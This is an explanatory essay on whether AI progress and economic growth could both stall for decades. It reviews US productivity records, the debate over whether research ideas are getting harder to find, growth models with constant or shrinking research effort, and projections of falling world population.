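# Could AI progress stall within a long economic stagnation?

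## What it would mean for AI and the economy to stall together

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade. Over the same years, productivity in the United States, the rich economy with the best records, has mostly grown slowly. Many people expect AI to speed up that growth. But AI could also stop improving while the economy slows further, and both could stay that way for a long time. A *multi-decade plateau* is a period of at least twenty years in which AI stalls and the economy stagnates. Its likelihood matters to anyone working on AI safety or governance, because they should plan differently if they have fifty years to prepare rather than three.

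### Growth and compounding

Economists usually measure growth by output per person, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Average income follows it closely. The Stanford economist Charles Jones pointed out in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years without straying far from that trend.

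Growth of 2 percent a year is easy to underrate because it compounds. After *t* years, income is 1.02^*t* times its starting level, so it doubles in about 35 years (ln 2 / ln 1.02). After 150 years it is between 19 and 20 times as high, which is consistent with Benjamin Jones's estimate in *AI in Research & Development* that American income per person is now 18 to 20 times its 1870 level. At 0.8 percent a year, income takes 87 years to double and only slightly more than triples in 150 years.

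Output per person can rise because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Hours have a ceiling, so in the long run growth depends on output per hour, also called labour productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, a US government agency, splits its growth into three parts:

growth in output per hour = contribution of capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills and experience + growth in total factor productivity

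Total factor productivity (TFP), which the Bureau calls multifactor productivity, is what remains after statisticians subtract the contributions of capital and labour from output. Economists treat it as a rough gauge of technology. *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015) lists other things it captures, including better management, public infrastructure and the displacement of weak firms by strong ones. TFP also drops in recessions for reasons that have little to do with technology, since firms keep staff they temporarily do not need. Averages over a decade or so are therefore more reliable than single-year figures.

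### The American record up to 2018

The figures below come from the Bureau and are average percentages per year. Rounding explains the small mismatches.

| Period | From capital | From skills | TFP | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1960–73 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1973–81 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
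| 2005–18 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the movement in output per hour comes from total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth stopped after 1973, resumed in the late 1990s and slowed again after 2005. The fast growth that ended in the 1970s began well before the Bureau's series starts. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, puts growth in output per hour at 1.50 percent a year in 1890–1920, 2.82 percent in 1920–70 and 1.62 percent in 1970–2014. TFP grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the other two periods.

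Computers and the internet produced the burst of productivity growth in the late 1990s. Firms that made information technology accounted for only about 5 percent of the economy but more than half of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in those years, according to Fernald and Wang. Productivity then surged in the early 2000s in industries that used the technology heavily, such as wholesale trade and telecommunications. These gains later faded, and TFP growth had already slowed before the recession of 2007–09, so the financial crisis cannot be the main cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the slowdown reduced output by $10.9 trillion between 2005 and 2018, or $95,000 per worker, and says economists still cannot fully explain it.

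Jones's straight line and Gordon's hump look hard to reconcile because Jones plots output per person and Gordon plots output per hour. After 1970 a growing share of women took paid jobs, which raised hours worked per person, so growth in output per person slowed less than growth in output per hour. The retirement of the large generation born after the Second World War now pushes hours per person down.

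### Cowen, Gordon and the word "stagnation"

Two economists gave the slowdown its best-known interpretation. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its low-hanging fruit: free land, easy technological breakthroughs, and bright but uneducated children. He dated the break to 1973. He calculated that median family income would have passed $90,000 if it had kept growing at its earlier postwar rate, a figure quoted in the Cato Institute's *Book Review*, which criticises his explanation. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University reached a similar view from the history of technology. Great inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, changed nearly every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970, a century Gordon regards as unique. Inventions since then have mostly improved entertainment, communication and the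 handling of information, and have changed food, housing and transport much less. He adds four "headwinds" to growth: rising inequality, slower gains in education, an ageing population and public debt.

A colleague of Cowen's objected in Cafe Hayek's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that "stagnation" means standing still, whereas Cowen often grants that living standards have kept growing, but more slowly. Gordon also forecasts slower growth for 2015–40. He starts with the growth in output per hour in 1970–94 and 2004–15, which was 1.38 percent a year, and leaves out the computer boom between those periods as a one-off. Subtracting 0.18 points for education gives 1.20 percent. Subtracting another 0.4, mainly for retirements, gives 0.80 percent a year for output per person, compared with 2.11 percent in 1920–2014. After allowing for inequality and for the taxes or benefit cuts that public debt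 will require, he forecasts that the median person's disposable income will grow by 0.3 percent a year.

*Stagnation* means decades in which output per person grows far more slowly than about 2 percent a year, and the slowdown isn't caused by a war, pandemic or other catastrophe. Gordon's forecast of 0.80 percent meets this definition, but it still allows for plenty of new technology. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, Gordon (2016) expects output per hour to be 35 percent higher in 2040 than in 2015, and he names AI, robotics and driverless vehicles among the innovations that will raise it. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about the economy and still expect AI to keep improving.

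### Where a stall would leave AI

An *AI stall* is a period of years or decades in which the best AI systems barely improve, regardless of how many people use them.

A stall that began in December 2026 would freeze AI at a high level. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. It can also fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and install and test software without help. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, where OpenAI reported 72.6 percent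 at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model. Newer models followed in November.

*Transformative AI* is a higher standard. It means AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. AI that was brilliant only at mathematics would not qualify, because technological progress includes better crops, drugs and power stations, which need experiments and factories as well as proofs. *Timelines* are probability distributions over when transformative AI arrives. For example, a person might give it a 50 percent chance by 2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. A plateau is one way it could arrive late in that distribution.

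### Four cases

AI can advance or stall, and the economy can grow or stagnate, which makes four combinations.

| | Economy grows | Economy stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances** | AI sustains growth or speeds it up | AI improves and output barely responds |
| **AI stalls** | Firms keep finding uses for existing AI | Multi-decade plateau |

The economy could grow at a wide range of rates while AI advances. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes one scenario in which AI raises growth substantially over 25 years and another, "business as usual", in which AI only sustains the 2 percent growth trend. The second scenario would disappoint investors, but it would not be stagnation.

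AI could also advance while the economy stagnates. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) thinks the technology is strong but productivity will probably disappoint, largely because checking what AI produces takes scarce expert time. If AI became good enough to double the rate of technological progress, though, the economy could hardly stagnate for many decades afterwards. This scenario therefore requires either that AI stays short of the transformative level or that its effects take a long time to arrive.

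AI could stall while the economy keeps growing, a possibility that is easy to overlook. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and firms spent most of that time redesigning factories and offices around them. Firms could likewise spend decades redesigning their work around the AI of 2026. The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* ends similarly, in a "bright winter" in which investment in ever-larger models collapses while coding assistants and research tools spread to tens of millions of users. The scenario's dates have already proved wrong, since it had capabilities levelling off by late 2026, but AI could still stall in a growing economy later.

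The subject here is only the remaining case, in which both stall. Much of the evidence people offer for it supports one of the mixed cases instead. We cannot tell from weak productivity figures whether AI has stopped improving, or from a record score on a mathematics test whether incomes will rise. The mixed cases also require different plans. If AI advances in a stagnant economy, transformative AI may still arrive soon, and safety work stays urgent. If AI stalls while the economy grows, the money and talent available to restart AI progress keep growing, so the stall is less likely to last.

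Confusing the cases also inflates the odds. The probability of a plateau is

P(plateau) = P(stagnation) × P(AI stall, given stagnation)

with both understood as lasting at least twenty years and overlapping. Suppose, purely for illustration, that stagnation and an AI stall each had a 20 percent chance. If they were unconnected, both would happen with a probability of 4 percent. If one always brought the other, the figure would be 20 percent. Most of the distance between those numbers depends on how strongly the economy and AI affect each other.

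### How each could drag down the other

Slow growth can reduce funding for research. In work that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reviews, the economists Daisuke Ikeda and Takushi Kurozumi argue that a financial shock makes it harder for firms to borrow, so they cut research and adopt new technology more slowly, which persistently lowers total factor productivity. AI is vulnerable to this because its leading developers need very large sums of money. Their budgets can grow faster than the economy while AI takes a rising share of output, but that share can't rise forever. Once it levels off, AI budgets can grow only as fast as the economy. Leaving population growth aside, they would then double every 35 years at 2 percent growth and every 87 years at 0.8 percent.

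It is less clear how much slow growth would hold back AI research. Fernald and Wang accept that the 2007–09 crisis may have hurt innovation through tighter credit, but they judge the effect modest compared with a slowdown that was already under way. A stagnant economy can also have plenty of money available to invest. Gordon observes that American firms had ample cash in the 2010s but preferred to buy back their own shares, which he attributes partly to a shortage of innovations worth investing in. If AI were the one field still offering good returns, investors might put more money into it because of stagnation elsewhere. Slow growth would probably cut off funding for AI research only if investors also lost faith in AI.

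AI affects the economy through new ideas. Researchers have had to work harder for each new advance, so steady growth has depended on a supply of large new technologies. Jones suggests that electricity, antibiotics and semiconductors may not have raised the growth rate, only kept it from falling. On that reading, AI is the next such technology, and growth would slow without it. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute, is cautious about an AI revolution but still hopes AI will help lift the United States out of its "productivity rut". A stall in AI progress would remove that way out, or at least limit it to what existing systems can do.

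The two effects form a loop in which weak growth cuts AI budgets, AI improves more slowly, and growth weakens again. Computing is the best historical test of whether weak growth slows a technology. American productivity growth fell sharply after 1973 and stayed low for over two decades, yet computing improved enormously. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a comparison by Jones in which an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. So a slow economy does not by itself halt a fast-moving technology. But the test was mild, because income per person still grew at close to 2 percent a year through most of that period. Nobody has yet seen what decades of growth at Gordon's 0.8 percent would do to a research effort as expensive as AI.

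## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Computing improved enormously in the decades of slow economic growth after 1973, but chipmakers had to employ many times more researchers to keep it improving. If other technologies work the same way, continued progress requires ever more research effort, and a plateau could begin just because that effort levelled off. The evidence most people cite for this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much progress a given amount of research produces in chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy. They found that it has fallen steeply in almost all of these areas.

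### How to measure research productivity

They start from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

*Research productivity* is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. Many models of economic growth, beginning with one that Paul Romer published in 1990, treat it as constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If the assumption is right, the measured ratio should stay the same from decade to decade.

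Nobody can count ideas directly, so Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever improves a technology by a set percentage. By this definition, going from 100 to 101 bushels of corn per acre takes as many ideas as going from 200 to 202. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper.

Counting researchers is an easier way to measure research effort, but it leaves out spending on equipment and materials. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide total spending on research and development (R&D) by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the budget could hire. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives an example. An industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. If spending and salaries both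 quadruple, it still has 1,000. Adjusting only for consumer prices would make effort seem to rise whenever the country got richer, and research productivity would appear to fall even in Romer's model. Using wages also allows for differences in talent, since less able researchers tend to earn less and so count for less.

### Moore's Law, worked through

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year (ln 2 / 2). Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided by wages. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. With the 1971 number set at 1, the division is:

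1971: 35 / 1 = 35

2014: 35 / 18 ≈ 1.9

Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as a researcher in 1971. That is a fall of nearly 7 percent a year, or a halving every ten years. Bloom and colleagues kept the same main finding in the version they published in 2020, reporting that the same doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which research is included. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall, while a broader count gives a 26-fold fall. Including only Intel's research gives a fall of nearly 350-fold, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

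### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version. For crops, research effort covers breeding and genetic modification. For diseases, Bloom and colleagues could not get reliable spending figures, so they measured effort by the number of published clinical trials and output by years of life saved.

| Case | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell | Years to halve |
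|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 9 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
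| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| Firms' sales | 3 decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 |

The decline is less uniform than it appears in the table. Adding research on pesticides and weedkillers to the crop figures shrinks the fall in research productivity for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and for cotton turns it into a rise of 1.3 percent a year. In cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and with just over one year in 2006. A field can evidently become easier for a decade or more before it gets harder. Drug approvals per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

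The firm data cover more of the economy but measure ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues followed American companies listed on the stock market and used growth in sales, staff, market value or sales per worker as a stand-in for ideas. Among the 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 9-fold on average, though it rose in about 12 percent of them. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, such as entry into a larger market. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern among firms in Germany and China.

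For the economy as a whole, the measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), whose growth rate fell by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s. Almost all of the 41-fold fall in research productivity therefore comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that did not speed up TFP growth.

Relative to the speed of progress, research difficulty rose less for chips than for anything else in the table. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent, so each 1 percent of improvement made further improvement about 0.2 percent harder. For the whole economy, the same figure is more than 3 percent, because TFP grew by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent. Chips still had one of the largest declines in research productivity in the table because the industry advanced so far.

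### Percentages or absolute gains

When the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong accepted that progress was getting harder by its chosen measure, but in *Should-Read* (2017) he asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, illustrates the problem in *Draft for comment* with a company whose sales double every year. One year it has five salespeople who each sell $1 million, and the next year it has ten who each sell $1 million. If "sales productivity" meant the growth rate of sales divided by the number of salespeople, it would have halved, from 20 (100 percent growth divided by five people) to 10 (100 percent divided by ten), even though each person sells as much as before.

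Whether ideas appear to be getting harder to find can depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In Clancy's simplified history of American corn, total agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Measured in bushels, progress got no harder, but the growth rate fell from 1.5 to about 1 percent a year. The difference between the two measures is larger for Moore's Law. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count about 3 million times, so the number of transistors added each year also rose about 3 million-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold, so the number added per researcher rose more than 160,000-fold.

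DeLong's objection therefore defeats the loose claim that researchers have become less capable or are discovering less. It does much less to rule out stagnation, because percentage growth can slow even if the yearly gain in income never falls. Suppose income grows by 2 percent this year and then rises by the same number of dollars every year. Growth falls to 1 percent after 50 years and to 0.8 percent after 75, the rate Gordon forecasts for the United States.

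### Rising difficulty and rising effort

Crawford mainly argues that growth need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find. Growth depends on both research productivity and research effort, so it can stay steady if effort rises fast enough. He adds that if difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Instead, growth accelerated over the centuries. Ideas were getting harder to find all along, so explaining the slowdown since the 1970s requires something that changed in the middle of the twentieth century.

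The economy-wide figures support him, since a 23-fold rise in research effort offset most of the decline. But at the measured rate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant, and these figures don't show what happens when it can't.

The method also cannot show whether extra research money was needed because problems got harder or was wasted, since any increase in research spending during steady growth lowers measured research productivity by the same proportion. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have shifted towards "defensive" research that protects their market position. Crawford points out that research productivity, like TFP, is only the result of a division. It can fall because of anything that goes wrong between the laboratory and the widespread use of an invention, including changes in law, culture or scientific institutions.

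Duplication is one such alternative. If many researchers chase the same discoveries, doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues tried a version in which idea output rises with the number of researchers to the power 0.75, so the 18-fold rise in chip research counts as roughly 9-fold (18^0.75). Even halving the growth rate of effort, which they call an extreme adjustment, leaves a 4-fold decline in research productivity. Duplication could explain a good part of the decline, but it would have to be severe to explain all of it.

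### Growth that the statistics miss

Free digital goods, such as maps and search engines, add little to measured output, however useful they are. If statisticians miss enough of this value, technology has advanced faster than TFP shows.

Unmeasured growth would have to be implausibly large to fully explain the long-run decline in research productivity. For research productivity to have stayed at its 1930s level, TFP growth in the 2000s would need to have been 41 times the measured rate, or about 41 percent a year if the measured rate was about 1 percent. Free software also can't explain why corn yields or heart-disease deaths responded less to research, because those measures don't involve prices.

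Mismeasurement matters more over short periods. Research productivity fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, so if measured growth was 1 percent a year, another 0.7 points of missed growth would cancel the decline. TFP also reflects more than technology. Clancy cites Dietrich Vollrath, who traced part of the slowdown since 2000 to changes that had little to do with technology, such as people spending more on services and moving house less often.

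Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, whom Clancy cites, also argue that the case studies miss most progress because it comes from new kinds of technology. Inventors replaced the horse with the car, for example, instead of breeding faster horses. Any single technology could then run into diminishing returns without slowing progress overall. The medical figures partly cover such shifts, since antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all count towards years of life saved. The economy-wide figures cover them more fully, because new industries also raise TFP. Neither set of figures shows the constant research productivity that a steady supply of new technologies should produce.

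### From invention to growth

The most serious recent challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which examines separately whether research spending still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. It links patents to census records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

Across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by the 2010s. Among publicly traded firms, the group Bloom and colleagues studied, the ratio ended lower than it began. These firms' share of domestic patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, so they have become less representative. Within a given firm, a 10 percent increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and more than 4.5 percent more in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues adjusted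 spending for consumer prices instead of wages. Skilled wages have risen faster than prices, so counting researchers instead of dollars would make the improvement look larger.

Most of the patents in a rising count could be trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. This looks more like a burst around a new technology than a steady decline.

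The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17 the figure was 3.7 points. But after allowing for firms' patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that the growth firms had in common declined from the early 1990s onwards. They suspect that inventions now spread less easily from one firm to another.

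How much this contradicts Bloom and colleagues depends on how much each patent adds to productivity. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, patents per researcher directly measure research productivity, which has not fallen. If each patent adds a fixed amount, a richer economy needs more patents for the same percentage growth, and both teams can be right. Fort and colleagues note that their results do not guarantee that ideas will grow at a faster rate when research spending rises. Their estimates also imply diminishing returns within each firm. Even in the 2010s, doubling a research budget was associated with only about 40 percent more patents (2^0.48 ≈ 1.4).

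Their case that markets are at fault is also less direct than their case about patents, because they inferred that inventions were failing to spread by looking at growth their other variables left unexplained. Crawford warns about this same kind of remainder. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* collects some independent support. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that firms' own productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attributed most of a related decline in competition to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders. The essay does not settle why this happened, and market power, regulation and poor financing are all possible causes.

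Another re-estimate suggests how research could benefit firms more while growth stays slow. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the effect of research on a firm's productivity had risen sharply. But rivals' research had also become more effective, so innovations went out of date sooner. They conclude that this faster obsolescence reduces research's contribution to productivity growth. A firm may need to invent more just to keep up with rivals, which looks much like ideas getting harder to find.

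### Papers and citations

Scientific papers offer evidence that does not depend on markets. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become steadily less "disruptive". On their index, a paper's score moves towards 1 when later works cite it without citing its references, which suggests that it replaced what came before, and towards −1 when they cite both, which suggests that it built on earlier work.

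If a database lists no references for a paper, the index gives that paper a score of 1 as soon as someone cites it, because no later paper can be recorded as citing its references. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst and colleagues (2024) checked original documents and found references in 93 percent of the sampled papers and 98 percent of the sampled patents that were listed as having none. After they removed such entries, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

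Funk (2025), one of the original authors, disputes this in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reporting that a substantial decline remains even with the critics' preferred data, index and exclusions. Funk also argues that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, since it included millions of editorials, obituaries and books. Missing references did inflate the original result, but the two sides still disagree about whether much of a decline remains. Until they resolve this, the index is weak evidence for either view.

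Other measures of science are less vulnerable to that error. Clancy calculates that almost 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes once went to discoveries published in the preceding 20 years, but that the share is now closer to 50 percent. Staša Milojević counted distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles and found that the number grew for most of the period since 1900 but has declined since 2005. Both results are consistent with a slowdown, though they could also reflect slower recognition by prize committees or changing fashions in titles. Neither measures how much research effort an economically useful discovery takes.

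### What survives

Steady percentage growth has usually required rising research effort, and this finding holds up. Clancy found few exceptions across the literature, and Fort and colleagues reproduced the pattern in their own data, where research spending roughly tripled after 1977 while sales per worker grew at a fairly steady rate. The claim that accessible ideas are running out is much less secure. The patent evidence counts against it, and economy-wide figures cannot distinguish the effects of harder problems from those of duplicated research or inventions that spread slowly.

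The cause of slow growth affects how likely AI and the economy are to stall together for decades. If discoveries are getting harder, AI developers will need ever more effort to keep improving their systems, and AI progress and economic growth are both more likely to stall. If discoveries are instead failing to turn into growth, AI could keep advancing while the economy stagnates. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding a vast number of AI researchers would be the right remedy if low output per researcher were the main constraint, but not if the constraint lies elsewhere. The historical data cannot show how much AI researchers would help, because Bloom and colleagues' series end by 2015 and Fort and colleagues' by 2021, before AI was doing much research of its own.

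## What happens to growth when research effort stops rising

Economists use a simple model to work out what happens when research effort levels off, because Bloom and colleagues' data can't show it. In this model, growth fades if research effort stays constant, and technology eventually stops improving if effort shrinks.

### The idea production function

An *idea production function* gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of ideas already found. A common version is

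growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and S is research effort, measured by the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast, and if λ is lower, the gain is smaller. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next one about 3 percent harder. The constant a covers everything else that affects research productivity, such as the quality of universities and laboratories.

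If β is zero, as in Romer's model, constant effort is enough for constant growth. If β is above zero, every advance slows the next one unless S rises to compensate. Growth stays steady only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. When research effort grows at a rate n, S^λ grows at λn. When technology grows at a rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn / β

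Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress for a while, but growth then gradually returns to λn/β. Economists call this theory *semi-endogenous growth*.

Jones (2022) finds in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the economy-wide data fit a β of about 3 if λ is 1. With those values, technology can grow by 1.3 percent a year only if research effort grows by 3.9 percent a year. Research employment in the rich countries of the OECD grew by 4.1 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, which was enough, but by only 2.8 percent a year between 2003 and 2018, which would support long-run growth of about 0.9 percent. In the United States, research employment growth fell from 3.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Adding China and Russia to the OECD total removes most of the slowdown, though Jones is unsure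 how much Chinese research advances the frontier rather than catching up to it.

### A worked example

Suppose technology grows by 1.3 percent a year today, which is Jones's estimate of the American average since 1950, and research effort never rises again. Growth after t years is then

1.3% / (1 + β × 0.013 × t)

With β at 3, growth is 1.3 / 2.95 = 0.44 percent after 50 years and 1.3 / 4.9 = 0.27 percent after 100. Jones measures technology in units that make output per person grow at the same rate in the long run, so output per person would also grow at these rates, which are well within the range of stagnation. Technology still improves without limit, but more and more slowly. After a century it is 1.7 times as good as today, compared with more than 3.6 times under steady growth of 1.3 percent. A lower starting rate makes little difference by then, since growth that starts at 1 percent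 falls to 0.25 percent after 100 years.

By the same formula, growth halves in 1 / (β × starting growth rate) years, or about 26 years here. The faster a technology is improving, the sooner its growth halves. For computer chips, β is only about 0.2, but density has grown by 35 percent a year, so with constant research effort that rate would halve in 14 years. After 50 years, density would still be growing by nearly 8 percent a year.

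If research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, technology approaches a ceiling. With λ at 1, the shrinking workforce will do only as much research in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years (1 / 0.01). The ceiling is therefore the level that constant effort would reach after a century, which is 4.9^(1/3), or about 1.7 times the present level. Half of that gain comes in the first 47 years.

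### Where past American growth came from

American growth since 1950 has been much faster than population growth alone could have sustained. Output per person grew by an average of 2 percent a year, which Jones divides roughly as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
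| Rising share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Growing population, and so more researchers | 0.3 |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised a worker's output by perhaps 5 to 7 percent. But neither years of schooling nor the share of people who do research can rise forever, and schooling has already levelled off among recent generations. When these sources run out, growth of 0.3 percent a year remains. Better education can't replace growth in the number of researchers either, because if each generation gets 20 years of schooling, each will be about as capable as the last.

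The two research figures are the least certain. Jones attributes 1 percentage point of growth to new ideas, then assumes that 1 percent more researchers eventually produces one-third of a percent more technology. A labour force growing by 1 percent a year therefore accounts for 0.3 points, and he assigns the remaining 0.7 to the rising research share without measuring that contribution separately. An earlier paper, *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014), used a measure of research effort that grew by 4.2 percent a year while the stock of ideas grew by 1.61 percent. The ratio is 0.38, close to Jones's one-third.

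The timing of the slowdown is uncertain. Jones accepts that past trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years, because only one or two people in every thousand do research, so there is room for that share to grow.

### Empty Planet and Expanding Cosmos

Once the share of people doing research stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Population size matters because everyone can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all share one spreadsheet program. More people produce more ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income.

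Most growth models assumed a constant or growing population. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones (2022) allowed for a shrinking population and found two possible futures. In the "Expanding Cosmos", couples have enough children for the population to keep growing, and living standards rise forever. In the "Empty Planet", they have slightly too few, and living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. The dividing line is a fertility rate of about 2.1 children per woman, so a difference that is trivial for a family, such as 1.9 versus 2.2, determines which future follows over many generations.

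The Empty Planet can occur even if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0). In that case, if technology starts out growing by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, income stops growing at 2.7 times its present level. With realistic values of β, it stops at 1.6 to 1.9 times. The survivors would not keep getting richer by sharing the existing machines and buildings, because capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more. That is faster than the population is likely to fall, so capital per person does not keep rising.

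Jones also found that delay can make the Empty Planet permanent. Parents don't account for the ideas their children might give everyone else, so they may have fewer children than would be best for society. A government that corrected this early could move the economy onto the path of the Expanding Cosmos. If it waited too long, the few people left would add almost nothing to a very large stock of knowledge, and even a planner who valued children for their future ideas would have little reason to want more of them. Jones did not offer this as a forecast, and he named AI that helps produce ideas as one way the model could be wrong.

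A small population is much less of a problem than a shrinking one. In the model, a population that stays at one billion keeps making discoveries indefinitely, as in the constant-effort example.

### Whether the population will shrink

World fertility has fallen from about 5 children per woman in 1950 to a little above 2, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below 2. The global replacement rate is nearer 2.2 than 2.1 because more children die young in poor countries. By that standard, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick think humanity has probably already fallen below replacement (*Terra Incognita*, 2026).

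Population keeps growing for decades after that point because so many people are still young. The United Nations expects it to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only about 9 billion, around 2056. Recent data favour the lower path, since 37 countries recorded 9.3 percent fewer births than the United Nations had projected (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026).

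How fast the population eventually falls depends on where fertility settles. Fernandez-Villaverde, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith, calculates that a fertility rate of 1.56 shrinks a population by about 0.9 percent a year, close to the 1 percent in the worked example. At 0.75, the population shrinks by 3.35 percent a year, and the ceiling on technology in the example drops from 1.7 to 1.3 times the present level. South Korea's fertility rate is near 0.75 now, but nobody expects the whole world's to fall that low. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's guesses for where fertility will settle range from about 1 in East Asia to 1.5 in northern Europe and 1.8 in very religious societies.

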